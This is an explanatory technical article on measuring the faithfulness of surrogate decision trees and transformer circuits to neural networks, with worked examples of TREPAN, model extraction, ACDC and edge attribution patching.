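# How faithful are greedily extracted decision trees and circuits to the neural networks they explain?

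## Extracted trees, circuits and what it means for them to be faithful

Extracted decision trees and circuits are two kinds of simplified explanation of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes numbers that encode an image, a loan application or a piece of text, passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear operations, and returns an answer. Training sets the parameters, but reading them explains very little because there are so many. GPT-2 small, the language model most often used in circuit studies, has well over 100 million.

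An extracted tree or circuit replaces a network, or one of its behaviours, with something small enough for a person to follow. Most methods build it by greedy search, taking the locally best step each time and never revising earlier steps. This is fast, but a step that looks best now can prevent a better result later, so the tree or circuit needs to be checked against the network.

### Imitating the network from outside

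A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on the input, in which each path ends at a leaf that holds an answer. In a tree for loan applications, the top test might be whether income exceeds 30,000 and the next, on one branch, whether existing debts exceed 10,000. To explain a network with a tree, one runs the network on a set of inputs and fits a "surrogate tree" to the network's answers instead of the true labels. The fitting algorithm usually picks the test at each branch with the highest information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of the answers after the split. Building a surrogate tree requires only the ability to query the network, without access to its interior.

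The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write it for a surrogate c, a network b and a set of inputs X as

fidelity(c) = (number of x in X with c(x) = b(x)) / |X|

If the tree and the network agree on 940 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 0.94. The calculation does not use the true outcomes, so a tree loses fidelity when it corrects one of the network's mistakes. Fidelity also depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If the network refuses 95% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf marked "refuse" has a fidelity of 0.95.

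### Drawing a transformer as a graph

A circuit consists of the network's own parts, so finding one requires a way of dividing the network up. Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a transformer first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, then applies a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention layer has several heads running in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later parts read. A final step converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.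 The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network gives it of coming next.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any part is the total of what earlier parts have written, and we can treat each contribution as a separate connection. In the resulting computational graph, the nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge carries the output of one node to a later one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives its edge count as 32,491. The count is so high because each head has separate edges for its query, key and value inputs.

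Researchers choose what each node in a circuit represents. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists finer options, down to single neurons or a separate node for every token position. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead uses features, which are directions in the network's activations that a second, smaller network picks out and that people find easier to interpret than neurons. The choice affects how large an explanation looks. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the behaviour, while a neuron circuit needed roughly 1,500 nodes to recover half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because feature circuits also contain error terms that each hold far more information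 than one neuron.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computational graph that is said to produce a given behaviour. In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. A correct circuit of this sort shows how the network does the task, whereas a surrogate tree can match every one of the network's answers without showing this.

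### Patching what lies outside the circuit

Researchers test a circuit on its own by replacing the activations outside it with other values, a method called patching or ablation. They cannot just remove the rest of the network because later parts still need input from it.

Zero patching sets the activations outside the circuit to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because 0 is arbitrary and later parts of the network rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean patching replaces the activations with their average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the patched activations would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is a large part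 of what the circuit has to work out.

Corrupted-input patching takes the replacement values from a run on an altered sentence. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. In their version the input to a node is the sum, over its incoming edges, of

i·z + (1 − i)·z′

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z is the sending node's output in the current run, and z′ is its output on the corrupted sentence. With every i at 1, this is the ordinary network on the original sentence. With every i at 0, it is the network on the corrupted one. Conmy and colleagues prefer to take replacement values from another input because more interpretability projects have done so. They also report an argument by Chan and colleagues (2022) that zeros and means both push the network too far from states it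 could actually reach.

### Normalised faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with everything outside it patched, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Putting a number on it takes a task metric m. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"; a difference of 3.0 means that the network makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, follow Marks and colleagues in defining

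normalised faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here "full" is the untouched network and "empty" is the network with every part patched. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full network, 0.2 for the empty one and 2.7 for the circuit under test. The score is (2.7 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.89, so the circuit recovers 89% of the distance between a network with no task information and the real one. Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% figure for their IOI circuit without subtracting a baseline. The full network averaged 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56.

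The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It can exceed 1 because some parts of a network work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and a circuit that omits them can have a larger logit difference than the full network. In the example above, a logit difference of 3.4 would give a score of 1.14. A logit difference of −0.4 would give −0.21, because the circuit would favour the wrong name more than the fully patched network does. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, advise reading a negative score as a real inversion of the behaviour rather than as measurement error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit for a three-person variant of IOI that scored −0.85 on that variant.

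A score above 1 can be a good result when the aim is to find the parts that help the network do a task. But for someone who wants the network's actual algorithm, 1.14 is an error much like 0.86, since the heads that suppress the answer are part of the algorithm too. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have conflated these two aims by using one word, "faithfulness", for both.

A small denominator causes a different problem, because it can make the score extreme. Suppose the full network reaches only 0.3 on a sentence and the empty circuit reaches 0.2. A circuit that reaches 0.6 misses the network by 0.3, as in the first example, but scores 4. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found one subject-verb agreement sentence where the score's distance from 1 climbed to around 80 as they enlarged the circuit. They trace most extreme values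 to sentences on which the full network hardly shows the behaviour. Averaging over many sentences before dividing makes such scores less likely, and Seth and colleagues mark a score as invalid when the denominator is close to zero.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the patching method, so a score reported without that method is hard to interpret. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit and got a median well over 100% when they patched edges at specific token positions instead of whole nodes. Patching in activations from individual three-name sentences instead of mean activations lowered the scores, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes.

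There is also no agreed minimum for how faithful a circuit must be. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges. Marks and colleagues hand-annotated a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, having set a high threshold to keep the annotation manageable. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model. At those levels, most of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit that people have examined.

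### Completeness, minimality and recovery

A circuit can have a faithfulness score of 1 and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a network runs two identical, separate sub-circuits and succeeds if either one does. Keeping one and patching the other still gives perfect faithfulness. They found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead.

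A circuit is complete if it contains every part that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. Wang and colleagues test for this by removing the same set of parts from the circuit and from the full network. If the circuit is complete, the two should behave similarly whichever set is removed. In the toy case, removing the one known sub-circuit leaves the explanation empty while the network still works. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets, and sets made up of a whole class of heads, gave small gaps between the IOI circuit and the full network. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a greedy search for damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

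To save computation, several later papers patch the circuit itself and test whether the rest of the network can still do the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this check because sampling too few sets can give an unreliable answer. *RelP* (2025) reports the result as a completeness score, where 0 is ideal. The check catches the toy case but can miss others. For example, suppose part A of a network feeds both B and a backup B′, and the circuit contains only A and B. Patching the circuit removes A, which leaves B′ without the input it needs, so the remainder scores 0 even though the circuit omits the backup. Removing B alone from both the circuit and the network would reveal the omission.

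A circuit is minimal if removing any part would make it less faithful, though some versions of this requirement are stricter than others. When the correct circuit is known beforehand, recovery measures how many of its parts a method finds and how many wrong ones it adds. Good recovery does not guarantee faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared two methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but on several tasks one method's circuits were clearly less faithful than the other's.

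### Outputs, mechanism and untested inputs

Measures of faithfulness partly separate three questions about an extracted tree or circuit: whether it matches the network's outputs, whether it contains the real mechanism, and whether the match holds on untested inputs. Fidelity and normalised faithfulness measure the match in outputs, averaged over the inputs tested.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its mechanism, and someone can build a surrogate that does this on purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues took models with biased decisions, trained on census income data and on criminal reoffending records, and searched for rule lists that agreed with the models while treating groups more equally. A rule list is a decision tree in which each test either gives a prediction or leads to the next test. They found lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than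 the models. A company could give such a list to an auditor as the explanation of its system. A circuit is harder to fake this way because its parts are in the network, but the backup heads show that a circuit can leave out parts the network uses.

To guard against failures on untested inputs, researchers usually score an explanation on data outside the discovery set, the inputs used to find it. Marks and colleagues do this, but they score their circuits only from layer 2 onwards because components in the earliest layers respond to specific words that may not recur. Mueller and colleagues keep a private IOI test set with names and objects absent from the public data. This guards against circuits that fit only particular words, but does less to guard against circuits that fail on new sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues found that for subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small relied on almost entirely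 different edges for two groups of sentence templates.

Errors on rare inputs barely change average fidelity. Some networks, for example, have a hidden trigger, a rare input pattern that switches them to a different behaviour. If the trigger occurs in one input out of 10,000 and a surrogate tree misses it, the tree's measured fidelity falls by only 0.0001, or not at all if the test set doesn't include the trigger.

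## How greedy tree extraction works

A surrogate tree starts as a single leaf that gives the network's most common answer. At each step, the algorithm picks a leaf, compares the tests it could place there and keeps the one with the best score, usually information gain.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how mixed the answers at a node are. If a share p_y of the inputs there get the answer y from the network, the entropy in bits is

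H = −Σ p_y log₂ p_y

It is 0 when all the inputs get the same answer. With two possible answers, it peaks at 1 when each accounts for half the inputs. Suppose a test sends n_v of the node's n inputs to child v. Its information gain is

gain = H(node) − Σ (n_v / n) H(child v)

CART, a tree-fitting algorithm from 1984, uses Gini impurity instead of entropy. Gini impurity is 1 − Σ p_y², the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the node get different answers.

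For example, take a network that computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3) on the eight possible settings of three binary features. It answers 1 on three of them (101, 110 and 111) and 0 on the other five, so the entropy of its answers is

−(3/8) log₂(3/8) − (5/8) log₂(5/8) = 0.954 bits

If the tree splits on x1, the four inputs with x1 = 0 all get the answer 0, so their entropy is 0. Of the four with x1 = 1, three get a 1 and one gets a 0, which gives an entropy of 0.811. The gain is 0.954 − ½ × 0 − ½ × 0.811 = 0.549 bits. If it splits on x2 instead, half of the inputs with x2 = 1 get a 1, and so does one in four of those with x2 = 0. The gain is then 0.954 − ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.811, or about 0.049 bits. The gain for x3 is the same by symmetry, so x1 goes at the top of the tree. Gini impurity leads to the same choice, since it falls by 0.281 for x1 and by 0.031 for either of the others.

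The rest of the tree grows like this:

| Test added | Gain at that node (bits) | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None (one leaf, answer 0) | – | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| x1 | 0.549 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| x2, where x1 = 1 | 0.311 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| x3, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | 1.000 | 8/8 = 1.000 |

The second test, on x2, has a positive gain but does not raise fidelity. Before it, the leaf for x1 = 1 gave the answer 1, which was right for three of its four inputs. The test splits these inputs into two that both get a 1 and two that get different answers from each other. The leaf for the second pair is wrong on one input whichever answer it gives. The test is useful only because it prepares for the test on x3. An algorithm that stopped as soon as fidelity failed to rise would have stopped at 0.875.

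### TREPAN

A tree-fitting algorithm that works from a fixed set of data has fewer inputs for choosing each test as the tree gets deeper. If 400 inputs divide evenly at every test, only 25 reach each node after four levels, and a test chosen on 25 inputs may reflect chance. But a network can label any input, so an algorithm that imitates a network can generate new inputs and use the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in the mid-1990s in an algorithm called TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) describes a later version with several changes.

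TREPAN uses the network as an oracle that can answer any query, and first relabels the training examples with the network's answers. Before choosing a test for a node, it counts the training examples that reach the node. If there are fewer than a set minimum, which Craven and Shavlik put at 1,000, it generates artificial examples to make up the difference.

To generate an example, TREPAN draws each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. Because it draws the features separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a loan applicant aged 20 with 30 years in work, and the tree may use up tests on matching the network's answers for them. Craven reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples at a node when they differ significantly from those higher up. He also considered drawing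 inputs uniformly from everything the tests allow, which would suit someone who wanted the same fidelity everywhere. He chose to follow the data because a small tree often cannot match a network everywhere, and he wanted it to do best where real inputs are common. The tree may therefore match the network poorly on unusual inputs.

TREPAN's tests can combine several conditions. An m-of-n test is true when at least m of its n conditions are true, so 2-of-{a, b, c} is true when at least two of a, b and c are. Trying every combination would take too long, so TREPAN also builds these tests greedily. It starts with the best test on a single feature, then tries adding a condition, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and continues while the score improves. The original score was the gain ratio, which corrects information gain's bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven later switched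 back to plain information gain because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes.

In the worked example, the top test remains x1 alone, because the best two-condition test that extends it has a gain of only 0.467. At the node where x1 = 1, the search starts from x2, which has a gain of 0.311. Adding x3 gives 1-of-{x2, x3}, which separates the answers completely and gains all 0.811 bits. TREPAN therefore reaches a fidelity of 1 with two tests instead of three. A reader still has to follow three conditions, so Craven and Shavlik report the number of conditions in a tree as well as the number of nodes.

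This inner search can also make a wrong choice. Craven gives the example of a network that computes 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3}. As single tests, "x1" and "not x1" split the inputs identically and have equal gain, but only a search that starts from "not x1" can reach the correct test by adding conditions. His version keeps the two best candidates at each step, so it can explore both. This makes the search for each test less greedy, though a test still cannot change once it is in the tree.

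To sample inputs below an m-of-n test, TREPAN picks the test's conditions at random, in proportion to how likely each is, and makes them true until enough of them hold. The resulting examples only approximately follow the modelled distribution given the tests on the path, although Craven states that they do follow it. For example, if the test is 1-of-{x2, x3} and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both features are 1 in a third of the inputs that pass the test, but in half of those that TREPAN generates. TREPAN never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies overlapping tests can be computationally hard.

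Most tree-fitting algorithms finish one branch before moving to the next. TREPAN instead expands the node N with the highest value of

reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at N and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. After the split on x1 in the example, the node for x1 = 1 scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the other scores 0. The score equals the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node, so it is the most that further tests there could add to fidelity. It does not show how much the next test will add, which in the example is nothing if TREPAN can test only one feature at a time.

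The order matters because TREPAN limits the size of the tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 tests, as many as in a full tree of depth four. A node also becomes a leaf if the network very probably gives one answer to nearly all the inputs that reach it. In Craven's version, the number of unanimous answers required is

z²(1 − ε) / ε

where ε is the share of exceptions to tolerate and z depends on the confidence level. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence, 52 unanimous answers are enough. If the network gives a different answer to one input in 1,000 at that node, 52 random queries will miss it about 95% of the time. Raising the minimum sample to 1,000 brings this down to 37%.

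Craven recognises that stopping early can cut off a branch just before a useful test, as in the worked example. He argues that m-of-n tests make this less likely, and it did not seem to happen in his experiments. TREPAN can also use separate data to measure the fidelity of every tree it has grown so far, and return the best one. Finally, it merges any branches whose leaves all give the same answer.

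### Sampling inside each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate inputs for the network to label, but they draw them from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the data. This model treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster but can be related across the data as a whole. For example, one cluster might hold young applicants with short careers and another older applicants with long ones. This avoids some of the impossible combinations that come from drawing each feature separately.

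Call this fitted distribution P. The algorithm grows a tree whose tests compare one feature with a threshold. Let f be the network and C the conditions on the path to a node. The impurity of the node is

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

The algorithm scores each node by multiplying its Gini impurity by the chance that an input reaches it. The gain of a test is the node's score minus the sum of its two children's scores. At each step, the algorithm finds the best test for every leaf and splits the leaf with the highest gain.

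It estimates these quantities from n sampled inputs, all drawn from within the leaf concerned. The simplest way to get such inputs would be to sample from the whole of P and throw away those that end up elsewhere. But if only one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 usable samples would take about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste. The tests on a path always reduce to a lower limit s_i and an upper limit t_i on each feature i, so a leaf is a box. The algorithm gives cluster j the new weight

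φ_j × Π [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)]

where φ_j is the cluster's original weight, μ_ji and σ_ji are the mean and spread of feature i in the cluster, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is the share of the cluster that lies inside the box. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the algorithm picks a cluster at random according to its weight and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve between the two limits.

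As n grows, the estimated gains approach their true values. Bastani and colleagues define the exact greedy tree T* as the tree that the same procedure would build with infinitely many samples. They prove that for any ε and δ above 0, some n is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree T satisfies

Pr[T(x) = T*(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs x drawn from P. The proof first shows that the thresholds in T approach those in T*, so that the chance of an input ending up in the wrong leaf shrinks to 0. It then shows that matching leaves get the same answer.

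The theorem requires a continuous, bounded distribution, and Gaussians with their tails cut off meet this requirement. It also requires a unique best test at every node and a unique most common answer at every leaf. The paper describes exact ties as very unlikely in practice, but the worked example has one, because x2 and x3 are equally good after the test on x1. If the tree had to stop after two tests, one run might test x2 and another x3. Both trees would have a fidelity of 0.875, but if their mixed leaves output 0, they would disagree on two of the eight inputs.

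Near-ties also matter in practice, because telling two almost equal tests apart takes many samples and the theorem gives no figure for n. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to predict diabetes risk, and compared the nodes in matching positions. With n at 2,000, an average of 52% of the nodes in two trees had the same test. With n at 20,000, the average rose to 67%, so about a third of the nodes still differed between runs. Sampling inside the leaf helps a good deal, since a method that discards unwanted samples reached only 22% and 25%.

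The theorem's most important limit is that T* is itself a greedy tree, so convergence to T* does not guarantee high fidelity to the network. More samples remove the random error from each choice of test, but another tree of the same size may still match the network better than T* does. For example, if the network computes the exclusive-or of two independent, evenly balanced features, every first test has a gain of 0 and T* is a single leaf. Bastani and colleagues accept greedy search partly for speed. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), they add that greedy search suits explanation because it puts more relevant features nearer the top of the tree.

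### Reading the hidden units

TREPAN and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues use only the network's answers. Other methods, such as Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED, build trees from its hidden units, the internal values between input and output. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, describes and extends CRED. CRED first fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from its hidden units, which might give the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, answer class 1". For each condition in these rules, it then fits another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the condition holds. Finally, it replaces the conditions on hidden units with the rules from these second trees, so the resulting rules predict the answer from the inputs.

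CRED works on networks with one hidden layer. DeepRED, by Zilke and colleagues, extends it to deeper networks by fitting trees that predict each layer from the one before. Substituting the rules from one layer into those of the next can produce a very large number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in four ways, it can become as many as 64 rules, and the next layer can multiply these again. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions as it goes. Every tree is still a greedy approximation, so errors in one layer can carry through to the final rules.

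*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents EC-DT, a method that converts a network of ReLU units into a decision tree without approximation. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each test in the tree checks whether one hidden unit is on, meaning that its sum is positive. Once we know which units are on up to a given layer, the next layer's sums are linear functions of the input. EC-DT therefore works through the network unit by unit, instead of choosing tests greedily, and each leaf holds an exact linear formula for the output.

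In the worked example, a network computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with a single ReLU unit whose sum is 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, and it answers 1 when the unit is on. EC-DT turns this network into a tree with just one test and a fidelity of 1. But the reader has to interpret a weighted sum, which would have hundreds of terms in a network with hundreds of inputs. The tree can also double in size with each hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues tested small networks with two layers of five units, which allow up to 1,024 combinations of on and off before the algorithm removes the contradictory ones. With 100 units, the limit is about 10³⁰. To get smaller trees, they also propose Extended C-Net, which fits an ordinary tree to the last hidden layer and uses the network's weights to express its tests in terms of the inputs. The resulting tree is not guaranteed to match the network exactly.

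A survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022) concludes that methods that read hidden units better preserve a network's structure and fidelity, while the others may give more compact trees. Query-based methods work on any type of model. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could also imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no hidden units. But a query-based tree can only be as good as the sample of inputs used to build it. CRED's intermediate trees, unlike query-based ones, describe hidden units, but the final substitution removes those units from the rules that people read.

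## How greedy circuit finding works

Greedy tree extraction starts with one leaf and adds tests, whereas the best-known greedy algorithm for circuits, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the network's whole computational graph and deletes edges. Conmy and colleagues built ACDC to automate the most laborious part of finding a circuit by hand, which is running the many patching experiments needed to identify the important connections. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, write the prompts, decide what counts as a node, and afterwards work out what each part of the circuit does.

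### ACDC step by step

ACDC takes a graph G, a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. It deletes edges by corrupted-input patching, so it first runs the network on the corrupted prompts and stores the activations.

To compare a partly pruned graph H with the full network, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token:

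D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) ln [p_G(t) / p_H(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and ACDC averages the result over the prompts. D is 0 when H gives every token the same probability as the network, and positive otherwise. If the network gives one token a probability of 1, a D of 0.9 means that H gives that token a probability of 0.41.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set H to the full graph G.
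2. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes after all the nodes that read from it.
3. Take the next node v and go through the edges into it one at a time.
4. For each edge w→v, patch the edge and calculate D for the graph without it.
5. If D rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no nodes are left, then return H.

For example, take a made-up network with heads A and B in its first layer and head C in its second. The input feeds all three heads and the output, C also reads from A and B, and all three heads write to the output. That makes nine edges. With τ at 0.05, a run might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

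| Edge tested | D before | D without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→output | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| B→output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Delete |
| A→output | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Delete |
| input→output | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B→C | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Delete |
| A→C | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Keep |
| input→C | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 | Delete |
| input→B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Delete |
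| input→A | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Keep |

The circuit that remains is input→A→C→output. Deleting input→C brought H slightly closer to the network, which can happen when two errors partly cancel. Deleting input→B changed nothing, because B had already lost both outgoing edges. Working back from the output makes such edges easy to spot, and a program can delete them without testing them.

### The threshold limits each step, not the total

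In the example, D ends at 0.09, although no single deletion added as much as 0.05. ACDC compares each new graph with the previous one, so small losses can accumulate. If 1,000 deletions each add 0.0009, all of them pass a threshold of 0.001, but together they add 0.9. After d deletions, the algorithm guarantees only that D is below d × τ. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, a threshold of 0.001 guarantees only that D stays below about 32, which is too high to be useful.

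Real totals are usually far below this limit, but they can still be many times τ. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With τ at 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of the graph's 1,377 edges and D was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. With τ at 0.095, it kept 34 edges and D was 1.2, although the average deletion added only about 0.0009 to D.

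The threshold therefore controls the circuit's size only indirectly, and its faithfulness even less directly, so researchers try several values and measure the finished circuits. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) tried three thresholds on each of ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness target of 0.9. For one behaviour, naming a country's capital, none of the three circuits reached the target. Capping the total rise in D would prevent this, but the edges that ACDC tested first could then use up the whole allowance.

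### Why the order of deletion matters

The effect of deleting an edge depends on which edges are already gone. In the example, ACDC could delete B→C because C still received the necessary information from A, but it then had to keep A→C. If ACDC had tested A→C first, it might have deleted that edge and kept B→C, leaving the circuit input→B→C→output. Either circuit would include only one of the network's two routes.

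Sorting the nodes from output to input doesn't determine the order of the edges into each node. By default, Conmy and colleagues go from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. But for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, they got better results by taking the heads in each layer in increasing order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so a circuit that changes with them partly reflects the search instead of the network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), small differences in the prompts can also affect which of the redundant edges the search keeps.

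The choice of metric can make the order in which edges are tested matter more. Conmy and colleagues considered deleting edges according to how closely the circuit matched the network's logit difference. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on IOI, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. Deleting a helpful edge lowers the logit difference, which brings the circuit closer to the network if its value was too high but further away if it was too low. Whether an edge is kept therefore depends on when it is tested. KL divergence avoids this problem because it can't overshoot, and it also works for any next-token prediction task.

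ACDC is slow because it runs the network again for each edge it tests. In Khadka's experiments it took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows at most roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) say in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for writing code, so testing them one by one would still be impractical.

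### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it. Syed and colleagues based it on a technique that Neel Nanda described in 2023. Let L be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, so that a higher L means worse performance. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

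where z_u is the output of u on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, calculated on the original prompt. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input to v changes, so multiplying it by the size of the change gives a first-order estimate of the effect.

Suppose u outputs (2, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at v is (−0.5, 0.1). Subtracting the original output from the corrupted one gives (−1, 2), so the score is (−1 × −0.5) + (2 × 0.1) = 0.7. EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would raise the loss by 0.7.

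For each pair of prompts, EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, then one forward and one backward pass on the original, regardless of the number of edges. A node's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so a small change has the same effect on the loss whichever edge it arrives by. EAP can therefore use one gradient per node input for all the edges into it, and a standard backward pass already computes these gradients.

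EAP's estimates can be poor. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of real patching and found an R² of only 0.27. For some edges, they changed the activation gradually from its original value to its corrupted one. The loss followed a curve, so a straight line from the starting point overestimated the final effect. The worst cases they examined all involved edges from the network's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens and their positions. They suggest using EAP to narrow down the graph and then running ACDC on what is left, which recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

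Even with perfect estimates, EAP can give low scores to both A→C and B→C when A and B supply the same information to C, because it scores each edge with every other edge intact. ACDC would keep one of them, because it measures the second after deleting the first.

### Saturated gradients and EAP-IG

A gradient describes only small changes, and a network's response can be flat near the original prompt but change further away. Suppose the loss is −min(a, 1) for some activation a, so raising a above 1 doesn't lower the loss any further. If a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching would raise the loss from −1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

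Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's answer. EAP-IG averages the gradient over m blends of the corrupted and original inputs:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts. The prompts must be blended as embeddings because there is no word halfway between "John" and "Sally", but a network can process the vector halfway between their embeddings. When m = 1, the only input is the original prompt, and the formula becomes ordinary EAP.

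In the example, suppose a rises in proportion to the blend. With m = 5, EAP-IG takes the gradient at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is (0 − 3) × −0.2 = 0.6. As m grows, the score approaches the true effect of 1.

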